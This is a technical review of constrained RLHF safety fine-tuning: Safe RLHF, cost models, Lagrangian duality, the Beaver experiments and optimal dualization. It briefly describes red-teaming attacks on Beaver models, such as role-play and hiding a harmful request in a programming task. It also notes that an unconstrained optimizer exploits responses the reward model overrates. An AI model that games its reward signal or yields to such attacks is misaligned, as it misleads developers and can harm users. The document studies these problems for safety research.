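# Safety fine-tuning of language models with human feedback: what experiments show and what has been proved

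## Constrained fine-tuning and the kinds of guarantee it can have

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a language model's responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce responses that the second model scores highly. Developers use RLHF to make models both helpful and harmless. These aims can conflict, since a model that refuses every question causes no harm but is useless. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) scores helpfulness and harm separately, and trains a model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm score below a limit.

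The evidence for the method was at first purely experimental. In *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Kline and Wei (2026) remarked that existing approaches "have only been validated empirically". They and other groups have since proved theorems about methods of this kind. The guarantee each theorem gives depends on how the problem is set up, and most of the set-up comes from ordinary RLHF.

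### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard recipe has three steps and goes back to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), in which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into the InstructGPT models. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, they hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers, then trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model is the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. A language model is a policy because it gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$.

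For the second step the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. The researchers fitted a reward model $r(x,y)$ to these rankings, which needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The chance that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a lead of one point about 73%, a lead of two points about 88%. The logistic function $\sigma$ is one example of a link function, an increasing function that turns a difference in score into a probability. Fitting the model means choosing its parameters $\phi$ to minimize

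$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $y_w$ is the response that the person preferred. The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to the choices people in fact made, so minimizing it is maximum-likelihood estimation.

Adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the differences between scores, and therefore this loss, unchanged. The scale therefore has no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues set one by convention, shifting the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. The choice of zero does not matter if the score is only to be maximized, but a limit such as "below zero" has no meaning until zero is defined. Dai and colleagues therefore had annotators label each response as safe or unsafe, as well as compare responses, and used the labels to train a cost model $c(x,y)$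 whose zero marks the boundary. A response with a cost above zero counts as harmful.

The third step is the reinforcement learning itself:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The training objective is the average reward for the model's responses to prompts drawn from a collection $D$, minus a penalty for drifting from the reference policy. This KL penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies. To compute the divergence, we sample responses from the model being trained and average the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under that model to its probability under the reference policy. The divergence is zero when the two policies assign the same probability to every response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025)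 explains that a larger $\beta$ keeps the model near its starting point, while a smaller one allows larger changes that increase reward. Some penalty is necessary because the reward model is only a proxy for human preferences, and an unconstrained optimizer will find responses that the reward model overrates.

Fine-tuning can put a hard limit on drift instead of penalizing it. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) first states the problem as maximizing reward with the KL divergence at most some $\Delta$, then gives the version with a penalty. The penalty's weight there is $1/\beta$, so a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. Safe RLHF also turns a limit into a penalty, but its limit is on harm.

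### Putting a limit on harm

Ouyang and colleagues ran into the conflict between aims directly. When a user asked for something potentially harmful, their training gave priority to helpfulness, while in the final evaluations they asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. With separate scores a developer can write the two demands down separately:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[c(x,y)]\le\tau$$

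Here $J(\pi)$ is the RLHF objective above, expected reward minus the KL penalty, and $\tau$ is the limit on expected cost. A policy's constraint margin is $\tau-\mathbb{E}[c]$. The policy is feasible if this margin is zero or positive, and violates the constraint if it is negative.

Many papers set a lower bound on safety, "expected utility at least $b$", instead of an upper bound on cost as in this formula. The two constraints are identical when $g=-c$ and $b=-\tau$. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the cost model of Dai and colleagues this way, with its sign flipped. It also measures safety relative to the reference policy, requiring an improvement of at least a chosen amount. This relative form doesn't need the scores to have a meaningful zero, since a shift in all the scores for a prompt cancels out of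 the comparison.

With a limit on cost, developers specify the requirement directly and the algorithm finds how much weight to give cost against reward. The alternative is to fix that weight in advance and subtract the weighted cost from the reward. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, object that the chosen weight has no straightforward relation to the cost of the resulting policy. Developers then have to find a suitable weight by trial and error, training and measuring a policy each time.

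### One response or a sequence of steps

The general form of such a problem is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). At each step $t$ the system is in a state $s_t$, the policy picks an action $a_t$, and the system moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the present state and action. Every step brings a reward and a cost. A discount factor $\gamma$ below one makes later steps count for less:

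$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le\tau$$

A language model fits this form in more than one way. The action can be the next token (a word or piece of a word), with the prompt and the text so far as the state. It can be the next turn in a conversation, in which case the user's reply helps determine the next state. Or it can be the whole response, after which the episode ends. This last case is a contextual bandit, and Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT this way. The model responds to a random customer prompt, and the reward model scores the response. Lambert describes this as the usual arrangement in RLHF.

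The bandit view makes the mathematics much easier because the model's replies don't affect which prompt comes next. But it leaves out harm that builds up over a conversation through replies that each look innocent. Liu and colleagues therefore chose a CMDP without a fixed end, since people may keep interacting with a model indefinitely. However, discounting gives later harm less weight, which is an odd way to count it. With $\gamma=0.9$, a harmful reply twenty steps in weighs about an eighth as much as the same reply at the start.

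### A price on harm

The standard tool for a constrained problem is the Lagrangian, which turns the limit into a price:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c]-\tau\big),\qquad\lambda\ge 0$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is the price per unit of expected cost. For any fixed $\lambda$, maximizing $L$ is ordinary RLHF with the reward $r-\lambda c$, so the existing machinery applies. (The best policy then even has an explicit formula, which Huang and colleagues exploit to find the price before training.)

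The difficulty is finding the right nonnegative multiplier $\lambda$. The dual function $D(\lambda)$ is the highest value of $L$ over all policies for a given $\lambda$. It is never below the best value of the constrained problem. For a feasible policy, the bracket in $L$ is zero or negative, so subtracting $\lambda$ times the bracket cannot lower the policy's value, and the maximum over all policies is at least the maximum over feasible ones. The minimum of $D$ is therefore the tightest upper bound of this kind. Strong duality means that this bound equals the highest value a feasible policy can reach.

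Proofs of strong duality usually need strict feasibility, also known as the Slater condition, which requires that at least one policy satisfy the constraint with some margin. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) defends this assumption on the grounds that a model that refuses harmful questions certainly exists, though it is less helpful. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) gives a way to check it. The condition holds if a candidate policy's estimated safety score, minus an allowance for error, exceeds the required minimum.

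The margin by which the safe policy undershoots the limit also affects how large the optimal $\lambda$ can be. Liu and colleagues use a lemma for their CMDP that bounds the optimal $\lambda$ by the difference in reward between the best feasible policy and the safe policy, divided by this margin. If the safe policy earns two points less reward and undershoots the limit by half a point, the optimal $\lambda$ is at most four. The bound goes to infinity as the margin shrinks toward zero.

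Strong duality is then easy to prove for single responses. The set of all policies is convex, expected cost is linear in the policy, and the KL penalty makes the objective strictly concave. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* notes that strict feasibility is therefore enough for strong duality, and that the optimal policy is unique. This argument fails in a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) because, as *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out, the functions involved are not concave in the policy. Paternain and colleagues still proved that the duality gap is zero. They described each policy by how often it visits each state-action pair, discounted over time. These visit frequencies form a convex set, and reward and cost are linear in them.

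Both arguments range over all policies, but a neural network with parameters $\theta$ can represent only some of them, and the problem is no longer concave in $\theta$, as *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) acknowledges. Paternain and colleagues showed that if a family of policies can approximate every policy to within $\epsilon$ in every state, the loss in the dual value is at most proportional to $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. They tested this on a small grid where an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. Coarser policies gave a larger gap, and with a very coarse one the agent failed to learn the task. They also conceded that commonly used policy families may not be rich enough for the theorem to apply.

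Strong duality can fail when the transition probabilities are uncertain. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example in which these probabilities are known only to lie in an interval and the policy must allow for the worst case. The duality gap in this example is positive, and it vanishes when the interval shrinks to a point.

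In practice most algorithms look for the price while they train. A primal-dual method improves the policy for the current $\lambda$, measures the expected cost, and then adjusts:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big\{0,\;\lambda_k+\eta\,(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}[c]-\tau)\big\}$$

The Lagrange multiplier increases when the policy violates the constraint and decreases when the policy satisfies it with slack, at a rate set by the step size $\eta$. The policy after step $k$, $\pi_k$, is called an iterate.

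When the optimal Lagrange multiplier is above zero, the optimal policy's cost is exactly at the limit $\tau$. Any error in estimating cost, or any slack in the optimization, can then push the trained model over the limit. A developer who wants a safety margin has to set $\tau$ below the highest cost they could tolerate.

### Five questions for every guarantee

Two theorems can both conclude that a method "satisfies the safety constraint" and guarantee quite different things. Five questions bring out the difference.

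1. Which quantity does the result bound? Dai and colleagues first wrote down the constraint they wanted, a cost of at most zero for every response to every prompt, and then replaced it with a constraint on expected cost, because the original is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning. The replacement is much weaker. Suppose nine responses in ten have a cost of $0.1$ and the tenth has a cost of $-0.9$. The average is zero, so the policy is feasible at a limit of zero, and 90% of its responses are harmful. A lower limit helps somewhat: if no cost falls below $-C$, an average of at most $-C/2$ implies that at most half the responses are harmful. A bound on the probability of harm has to come from a different constraint or from a good deal of slack.

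2. Who judges harm? In most theorems $c$ is a given function, and in training it is a learned model. Learned scores make mistakes. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues predicted 72.4% of the choices of the labelers they had learned from and 69.6% of the choices of others. People are not a simple standard either. The same researchers at first asked labelers whether an output was "potentially harmful", and gave this up because it took too much speculation about how somebody would use the output.

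3. On which prompts? An expectation over $D$ covers prompts drawn from $D$. It can hide a rare kind of prompt on which the model nearly always fails, and it does not extend to users who search for such prompts on purpose. Where training relies on a fixed dataset there is a related worry about responses, known as coverage: the data may contain few examples of what the trained model will go on to write.

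4. At what time does the guarantee hold? Many convergence theorems bound an average over all iterates. If the expected cost swings between $+1$ and $-1$ from one step to the next, its average is zero, and half of the iterates violate a limit of zero. Picking an iterate at random would meet the limit on average, but developers normally keep one model, often the last. Huang and colleagues warn that standard primal-dual updates need not converge even though the problem over all policies is convex. Stronger results cover the last iterate, or every iterate along the way, or a finished model that has passed a test on held-out prompts.

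5. For which class of policies? The answer may be all policies, or tables with a separate entry for each state and action, or neural networks under some condition on how well they approximate. Liu and colleagues prove their theorems for tables and leave deep networks to future work. A language model's probabilities come from shared parameters, so a change made for one prompt alters its behavior on others, which cannot happen in a table.

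### What experiments can establish, and what theorems can

An experiment measures a model that someone has trained, and people can judge its outputs. Ouyang and colleagues report that labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in 85 ± 3% of comparisons, on prompts from customers absent from the training data. No theorem could have supplied this figure, because it depends on what those labelers like. Experiments also reveal effects that nobody put into the objective. The same models got worse on several public benchmarks during RLHF, and the researchers then changed the training to reduce the decline.

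Experiments provide weak evidence about rare events and untested training runs. If a tester draws 3,000 responses at random and finds none harmful, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate of harmful responses is below about one in a thousand for prompts from that source. A service that answers millions of requests could still produce thousands of harmful responses at that rate. Training with a different random seed, dataset or limit $\tau$ requires a new experiment.

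A theorem covers every case that meets its assumptions, including training runs that nobody has tried. It can show how an error shrinks with more data or training steps, and which assumptions the result depends on. It can also prove that something is impossible, which no number of failed attempts can do. But only measurement can establish whether the assumptions hold in practice, such as whether a particular cost model tracks human judgment or a particular network comes close enough to the best policy.

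## Safe RLHF: a method supported by experiments

The original evidence for Safe RLHF comes from three models, Beaver-v1 to Beaver-v3, which Dai and colleagues at Peking University trained one after another and had people evaluate. Much of the later theory starts from their formulation.

### Separate judgments of help and harm

In ordinary RLHF, annotators judge which of two responses is better overall. Suppose a user asks how to become a serial killer, and one response refuses and mentions the legal risks while the other sets out a plan. The plan follows the instruction better, but the refusal is safer. Annotators who can give only one ranking must decide which quality matters more, and they will not all decide the same way.

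Dai and colleagues collected separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. Annotators first checked each question and its answer together against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, financial crime, privacy violation, self-harm and child abuse, and labeled the pair safe only if it posed no risk in any category. They then ranked the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Of about 200 candidate annotators, the team kept the 70 who passed a test that required 90% agreement with the researchers' answers.

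Much of the data is public. In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) released 333,963 safety labels covering 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs, along with 361,903 comparisons on each of the two criteria. They also required that a response labeled "safe" always rank as less harmful than one labeled "unsafe".

To see whether judging helpfulness and safety separately helped, Dai and colleagues had annotators give a single overall preference for the responses from their first round. Annotators agreed 61.65% of the time on this single ranking, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. However, in the larger BeaverTails release, agreement on the separate rankings was only 62.39% for helpfulness and 60.91% for harmlessness, about the same as for the single ranking. The comparison is loose because the datasets differ, but the gain from splitting may be smaller than in the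 first round. Annotators agreed much more often, 81.68% of the time, on the yes-or-no safety label.

### Why the cost model needs safety labels

As the previous section noted, comparisons fix the scores for a prompt only up to a shift, so they cannot say where harm begins. To see what this does to a limit on cost, take any function $b(x)$ of the prompt and define

$$c'(x,y)=c(x,y)+b(x).$$

The comparison loss is the same for $c'$ as for $c$, but the expected cost changes by $\mathbb{E}[b(x)]$. For example, a policy with an expected cost of $1$ violates a limit of zero. Subtracting $2$ from every score makes the policy feasible without changing its behavior or how well the scores fit the comparisons. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because the shift doesn't affect the loss on any of them.

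Training a neural network on comparisons still produces scores with some particular shift, and Dai and colleagues tested whether that shift could be used to classify responses as safe or unsafe. They trained a cost model on the first round's harmlessness comparisons without the safety labels. On the test set, it correctly predicted 69.5% of the comparisons but only 55.4% of the safety labels, barely better than guessing. The scores of safe and unsafe responses overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them. Adding the same constant to every score would therefore not have fixed the model.

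Their solution was to add the safety labels to the loss. Let $y_w$ be the more harmful response of a pair and $y_l$ the less harmful one, and let $s$ be $+1$ for a response with the label "unsafe" and $-1$ for a safe one. The cost model then minimizes

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(c_\psi(x,y_w)-c_\psi(x,y_l)\big)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_w\,c_\psi(x,y_w)\big)+\log\sigma\big(s_l\,c_\psi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

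The first expectation is the usual comparison loss. The second is small when unsafe responses have positive costs and safe responses have negative ones. This still fits the Bradley-Terry model if we imagine, for each prompt, a virtual response $y_0$ exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe, with a cost of zero. The label "unsafe" then means that $y$ is more harmful than $y_0$, which has probability

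$$P(y\succ y_0\mid x)=\sigma\big(c_\psi(x,y)-0\big)=\sigma\big(c_\psi(x,y)\big).$$

The probability for a safe response is $\sigma(-c_\psi(x,y))$. Nobody has to write $y_0$, since only its score enters the formula. Every prompt now has a fixed point on the scale, so shifting the scores would worsen the fit to the labels. With the labels included, the first-round cost model correctly classified 95.62% of the test responses as safe or unsafe, and its accuracy on comparisons rose from 69.5% to 74.47%.

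The labels fix the zero of the cost scale, but other values are harder to interpret. If the loss had only the label terms, $c$ would be the log-odds that an annotator calls the response unsafe, and a cost of $3$ would mean a probability of about 95%. A response that every annotator finds mildly offensive could then have the same cost as one that every annotator finds dangerous. The comparisons add information about the degree of harm, but only between responses to the same prompt.

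*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) describes a related problem: Bradley-Terry models tend to infer a symmetric distribution of costs, while the true distribution in safety problems usually has a heavy tail of rare outcomes with very high costs. The estimated average cost is then too low, so a policy that appears to meet the limit takes more risk than the developer intended. The paper concerns sequential decisions in general, so it is unclear how far this applies to the Beaver cost models.

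Other researchers object to the label terms themselves. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) drops them because they artificially inflate the cost of harmful responses and deflate the cost of harmless ones. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) claims that they penalize safe responses too heavily. In its example, a safe response with a cost of $-0.92$ and an unsafe one with a cost of $2.61$ give a loss above 12. But the example puts the safe response where Dai and colleagues put the more harmful one. With the responses in the correct order, the loss is about 0.44. Most of this loss still comes from the label terms, which keep pushing scores away from zero after the signs are right, so the effect is real but much smaller than in the example. In the second and third rounds, Dai and colleagues also added a small penalty on large scores, which works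 against this effect.

### From every response to the average response

With a meaningful zero, the researchers could write down what they wanted. Equation 9 of their paper is

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad c(x,y)\le 0\ \text{ for all } x\sim D,\ y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x).$$

Equation 10 replaces the constraint with

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}[c(x,y)]+d\le 0.$$

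Safe RLHF makes this change because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that every response is safe. An ordinary language model cannot satisfy equation 9 literally, because it gives every possible string of tokens, including harmful ones, a probability above zero. Methods with rectified penalties, covered in a later section, return to costs on individual responses.

The constant $d$ is meant to restore some of the lost strictness. In the previous section's notation, the limit is $\tau=-d$, and Dai and colleagues set $\tau$ to $0$ in the first round and $-3$ in the other two. A limit of $-3$ requires the average score to be well inside the safe region, but it does not determine what fraction of responses are harmful. If three quarters of the responses score $-6$ and one quarter score $+6$, the average is $-3$. Scores of this size are common for the Beaver cost models.

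### The training loop

The policy learns by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that makes better-scoring responses more likely while limiting how far each update can move the model. At each step the language model answers a batch of prompts, and the reward and cost models score the complete responses. PPO then adjusts the policy to increase the average of

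$$\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda\,c(x,y)}{1+\lambda}-\frac{\beta}{2}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Dividing by $1+\lambda$ keeps the updates at a similar size when $\lambda$ is large. After the policy update, the algorithm adjusts the multiplier:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}[c]+d\big).$$

The algorithm estimates the expectation with a moving average of recent costs. Updating $\ln\lambda$ keeps $\lambda$ positive without clipping it at zero, and means that each update multiplies $\lambda$ by a factor. With the first round's step size $\alpha=0.01$ and an average cost two points over the limit, $\lambda$ grows by about 2% per step when it equals $1$ and by about 10% when it equals $5$. When $\lambda$ is near zero, it hardly changes, so it responds slowly if costs rise again.

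The algorithm differs from the textbook primal-dual method in that its updates of the policy and $\lambda$ use different Lagrangians. If we multiply the policy's objective by $1+\lambda$, the weight on the KL penalty becomes $\beta(1+\lambda)/2$, so a larger $\lambda$ penalizes harm more and also ties the model more closely to the reference policy. The update of $\lambda$ omits this KL term and depends only on cost. A standard convergence proof would require both updates to use the same Lagrangian.

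The reference policy also changes between rounds. In the second round it is Beaver-v1 rather than the original model, so the KL penalty limits drift within each round but not over training as a whole. To preserve general ability, the researchers mixed in supervised training on the original instruction data throughout.

### What the experiment found

Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on 52,000 instruction-following examples. They chose it partly because it gives both harmless and harmful responses to the same prompt, which leaves room for improvement. In each round, they generated responses with the latest model, collected judgments, trained new reward and cost models, and ran the loop above.

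From the second round on, the researchers also attacked the latest model by hand (red-teaming) and added the prompts that worked to the training data. Dai and colleagues report 464 such prompts in the second round and 636 in the third, out of roughly 5,000 in each. When asked for the ideal murder weapon, Beaver-v1 declined to answer but then discussed knives and guns. Other successful attacks used role-play or hid the harmful request in a programming task.

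The learned scores guided this training, and their accuracy on test data varied. The last row of the table is calculated from the published counts of response pairs.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model: correct comparisons | 78.13% | 75.73% | 77.32% |
| Cost model: correct comparisons | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% |
| Cost model: correct safety labels | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% |
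| Pairs in which both responses were unsafe | 44% | 21% | 6% |

The cost model became worse at detecting harm as harm became rarer and, presumably, subtler. By the third round, about 88% of the responses were safe, counting each response once for every pair it appeared in. On data with that mix, labeling every response safe would be right about 88% of the time, slightly more often than the cost model. Another cost model, trained on balanced data from all three rounds and used for evaluation, got 85.83% of safety labels and 70.44% of comparisons right.

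The main result is from human evaluation, in which annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. The researchers also converted human judges' head-to-head comparisons into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Beaver-v3 was ahead of Alpaca-7B by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, these leads correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge, the leads were 245 and 268 points.

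Dai and colleagues also tested whether adjusting $\lambda$ during training is better than fixing it. They trained models on $r-\nu c$ with the weight $\nu$ fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. Very low or high weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but less than Safe RLHF did.

This result is odd in theory. When strong duality holds and the best policy is unique, fixing the weight at the optimal multiplier gives the same policy as solving the constrained problem, so some fixed weight should do just as well. Perhaps the right weight lay between those tested, or a changing $\lambda$ helps a neural network reach a good policy. The judge may also have mattered, because this comparison relied on GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 was instructed to look for additional helpful information once a response was safe, even when scoring harmlessness,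 so the harmlessness score partly measured helpfulness. The experiment does support the practical claim that the algorithm found a good weight without a search.

The design of the cost model seems to matter more. In an early version of the experiment, Ji and colleagues replaced the cost model with 14 classifiers, one for each category of harm. With the better of two ways of combining the classifiers, the resulting model beat Alpaca-7B on harmlessness in 64.50% of comparisons, compared with 82.57% for Safe RLHF and 68.64% for training on a single mixed ranking. GPT-4 again judged the comparisons.

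### How far the evidence reaches

The paper does not prove that the updates converge or that the trained model stays within some fixed distance of the limit. The five questions from the previous section still apply, and some of them have different answers for training and testing.

The algorithm controls the average of a learned cost during training, but people evaluated the results by counting harmful responses. That count is much closer to the original requirement in equation 9 than the training constraint is, and it is the best argument for the method. The share of harmful responses fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, a drop far too large to be explained by disagreement between annotators. The 2.45% figure also does not depend on whether the cost model is accurate, whether $\lambda$ converged or whether strong duality holds for a neural network.

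The people who judged the final models used the same 14 harm categories that had guided the training data, so both the training and the test could have missed any harm outside those categories. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the categories may be incomplete and that their annotators had similar cultural backgrounds.

The evaluation prompts came from three sources: prompts written for the 14 categories, open-source prompts left out of training, and a tenth of the prompts from each round of red-teaming. The researchers' own attacks were therefore used for both training and testing. A model can learn to resist one team's style of attack and remain vulnerable to others, so the result is weak evidence that the model would resist new kinds of attack. The 2.45% figure is also not an estimate for everyday use, where most requests are harmless. All the conversations consisted of a single question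 and answer, which Dai and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

The test covers only the finished model of each round, not the intermediate policies. Oscillation of $\lambda$, discussed in a later section, therefore does not undermine the measured result, though it could affect the next training run. The test also covers only a single line of 7-billion-parameter models, without repeated runs from other random seeds. Such repeats would be useful because *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that seemingly inconsequential changes to a fine-tuning set-up caused surprising variation in the results of a safety benchmark.

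### Later experiments

The most direct extension, *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025), comes from the same university and applies the method to three models of about 7 billion parameters that take images as well as text. The researchers found that annotators gave inconsistent safety labels because they focused on different parts of an image, and added three grades of severity to reduce the problem. They relied on GPT-4o both to annotate the data and to judge the results, so their evidence lacks the human measurement that makes the original study persuasive.

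Judged this way, models trained with Safe RLHF-V beat their starting points on both safety and helpfulness in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, though some margins were small. The lowest safety win rate was 53.4%. In some cases, training for safety alone produced safer models than Safe RLHF-V did. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on the researchers' own benchmark, training for safety alone won 95.7% of safety comparisons, while Safe RLHF-V won 57.9%. This would be expected, since Safe RLHF-V maximizes helpfulness once the safety limit is met.

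Ji and colleagues also found that plain updates of the multiplier $\lambda$ could make the model collapse, so they capped it. In their training curves, $\lambda$ quickly rose to the cap, stayed there while harmful outputs became less likely, oscillated, and finally fell to zero. The cap makes training more stable, but in theory, a cap below the optimal multiplier makes the penalty too weak to enforce the limit. They give no rule for choosing a cap that avoids this. When they fixed $\lambda$ instead of updating it, results depended heavily on its value, and extreme values led to gibberish. With updates, both win rates stayed near 70% whatever the starting value.

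The Safe RLHF paper also measured how much data the cost model needs. With 5,000 comparisons, the cost model ranked 54.5% of test pairs correctly, while the reward model ranked 82.2% correctly. With 30,000, the figures were 80.4% and 86.3%. Harm was harder to learn than helpfulness, which is a concern because the method relies on the cost model for safety.

The group has also enlarged its text data. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2025) contains 166,800 preference judgments, some made separately for helpfulness and harmlessness and some as a single overall choice, so other researchers can compare the two kinds of annotation.

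Independent tests of the BeaverTails data have had mixed results. *OOD-MMSafe* (2026) examines whether models notice a danger behind an innocently worded question. It trained models on BeaverTails with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The score for recognizing risk rose from 0.09 to 0.30 for LLaVA-1.5-7B but fell from 0.58 to 0.49 for the more capable Qwen3-4B. On openly malicious questions, scores rose steeply for all models. The paper suggests that the training teaches fixed forms of refusal more than an understanding of consequences. These models were trained without a cost constraint, so the experiments test the data but not Safe RLHF itself.

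No independent group appears to have repeated the human evaluation of the Beaver models. Researchers have instead used parts of the original study to evaluate new models. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) scores its models with the reward and cost models that the Beaver project trained for evaluation. It also uses the project's instructions for comparing responses, with GPT-5.1 in place of GPT-4. Any systematic error in the 2023 cost model therefore carries over into the 2026 scores. The GPT-5.1 comparisons provide a partial check because GPT-5.1 was not trained on the Beaver annotations, but they rely on the same written definition of harm.

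## Optimal dualization: solving for the penalty weight before training

Finding the best fixed $\lambda$ by trial and error requires training a separate model for each candidate. Huang and colleagues showed how to compute the best $\lambda$ from the reference model's responses, before any fine-tuning. The constrained problem then becomes an ordinary RLHF problem with one fixed reward. The method is called optimal dualization because it first solves the dual problem by finding the $\lambda$ that minimizes $D(\lambda)$.

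### A formula for the best policy

Fix a prompt $x$ and a value of $\lambda$, and combine reward and cost into one score:

$$s_\lambda(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\big(c(x,y)-\tau\big).$$

For this prompt, maximizing the Lagrangian means choosing the probabilities $\pi(y\mid x)$ that maximize

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\Big[s_\lambda(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big].$$

To find them, multiply each reference probability by $e^{s_\lambda/\beta}$ and rescale the results so that they sum to one:

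$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{s_\lambda(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_\lambda(x)},\qquad Z_\lambda(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{s_\lambda(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $s_\lambda=\beta\log(\pi_\lambda/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z_\lambda$. If we substitute this into the sum, it becomes

$$\beta\log Z_\lambda(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\lambda(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

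The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative. The maximum is therefore $\beta\log Z_\lambda(x)$, and only $\pi_\lambda$ reaches it. Averaging over prompts gives the dual function in closed form:

$$D(\lambda)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\log\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\,e^{\left(r(x,y)-\lambda(c(x,y)-\tau)\right)/\beta}\Big].$$

The inner expectation is over responses from the existing reference model, so a developer can estimate $D$ at any $\lambda$ by sampling from that model and scoring the samples. If the policy can be any distribution, strict feasibility guarantees strong duality, so the policy $\pi_{\lambda^\star}$ for the $\lambda^\star$ that minimizes $D$ solves the constrained problem.

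Even with the formula, a network has to be trained to imitate $\pi_{\lambda^\star}$. Nobody can sample from it directly, because computing $Z_\lambda(x)$ exactly would mean summing over every possible response.

### Finding λ

Differentiating $D$ gives two simple expressions:

$$D'(\lambda)=\tau-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[c],\qquad D''(\lambda)=\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\lambda(\cdot\mid x)}\,c(x,y)\big].$$

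The slope of $D$ at $\lambda$ is the constraint margin of $\pi_\lambda$. The second derivative is a variance divided by $\beta$, so it is never negative and $D$ is convex. If $\lambda^\star$ is positive, the slope there is zero, so the best policy's cost is exactly at the limit.

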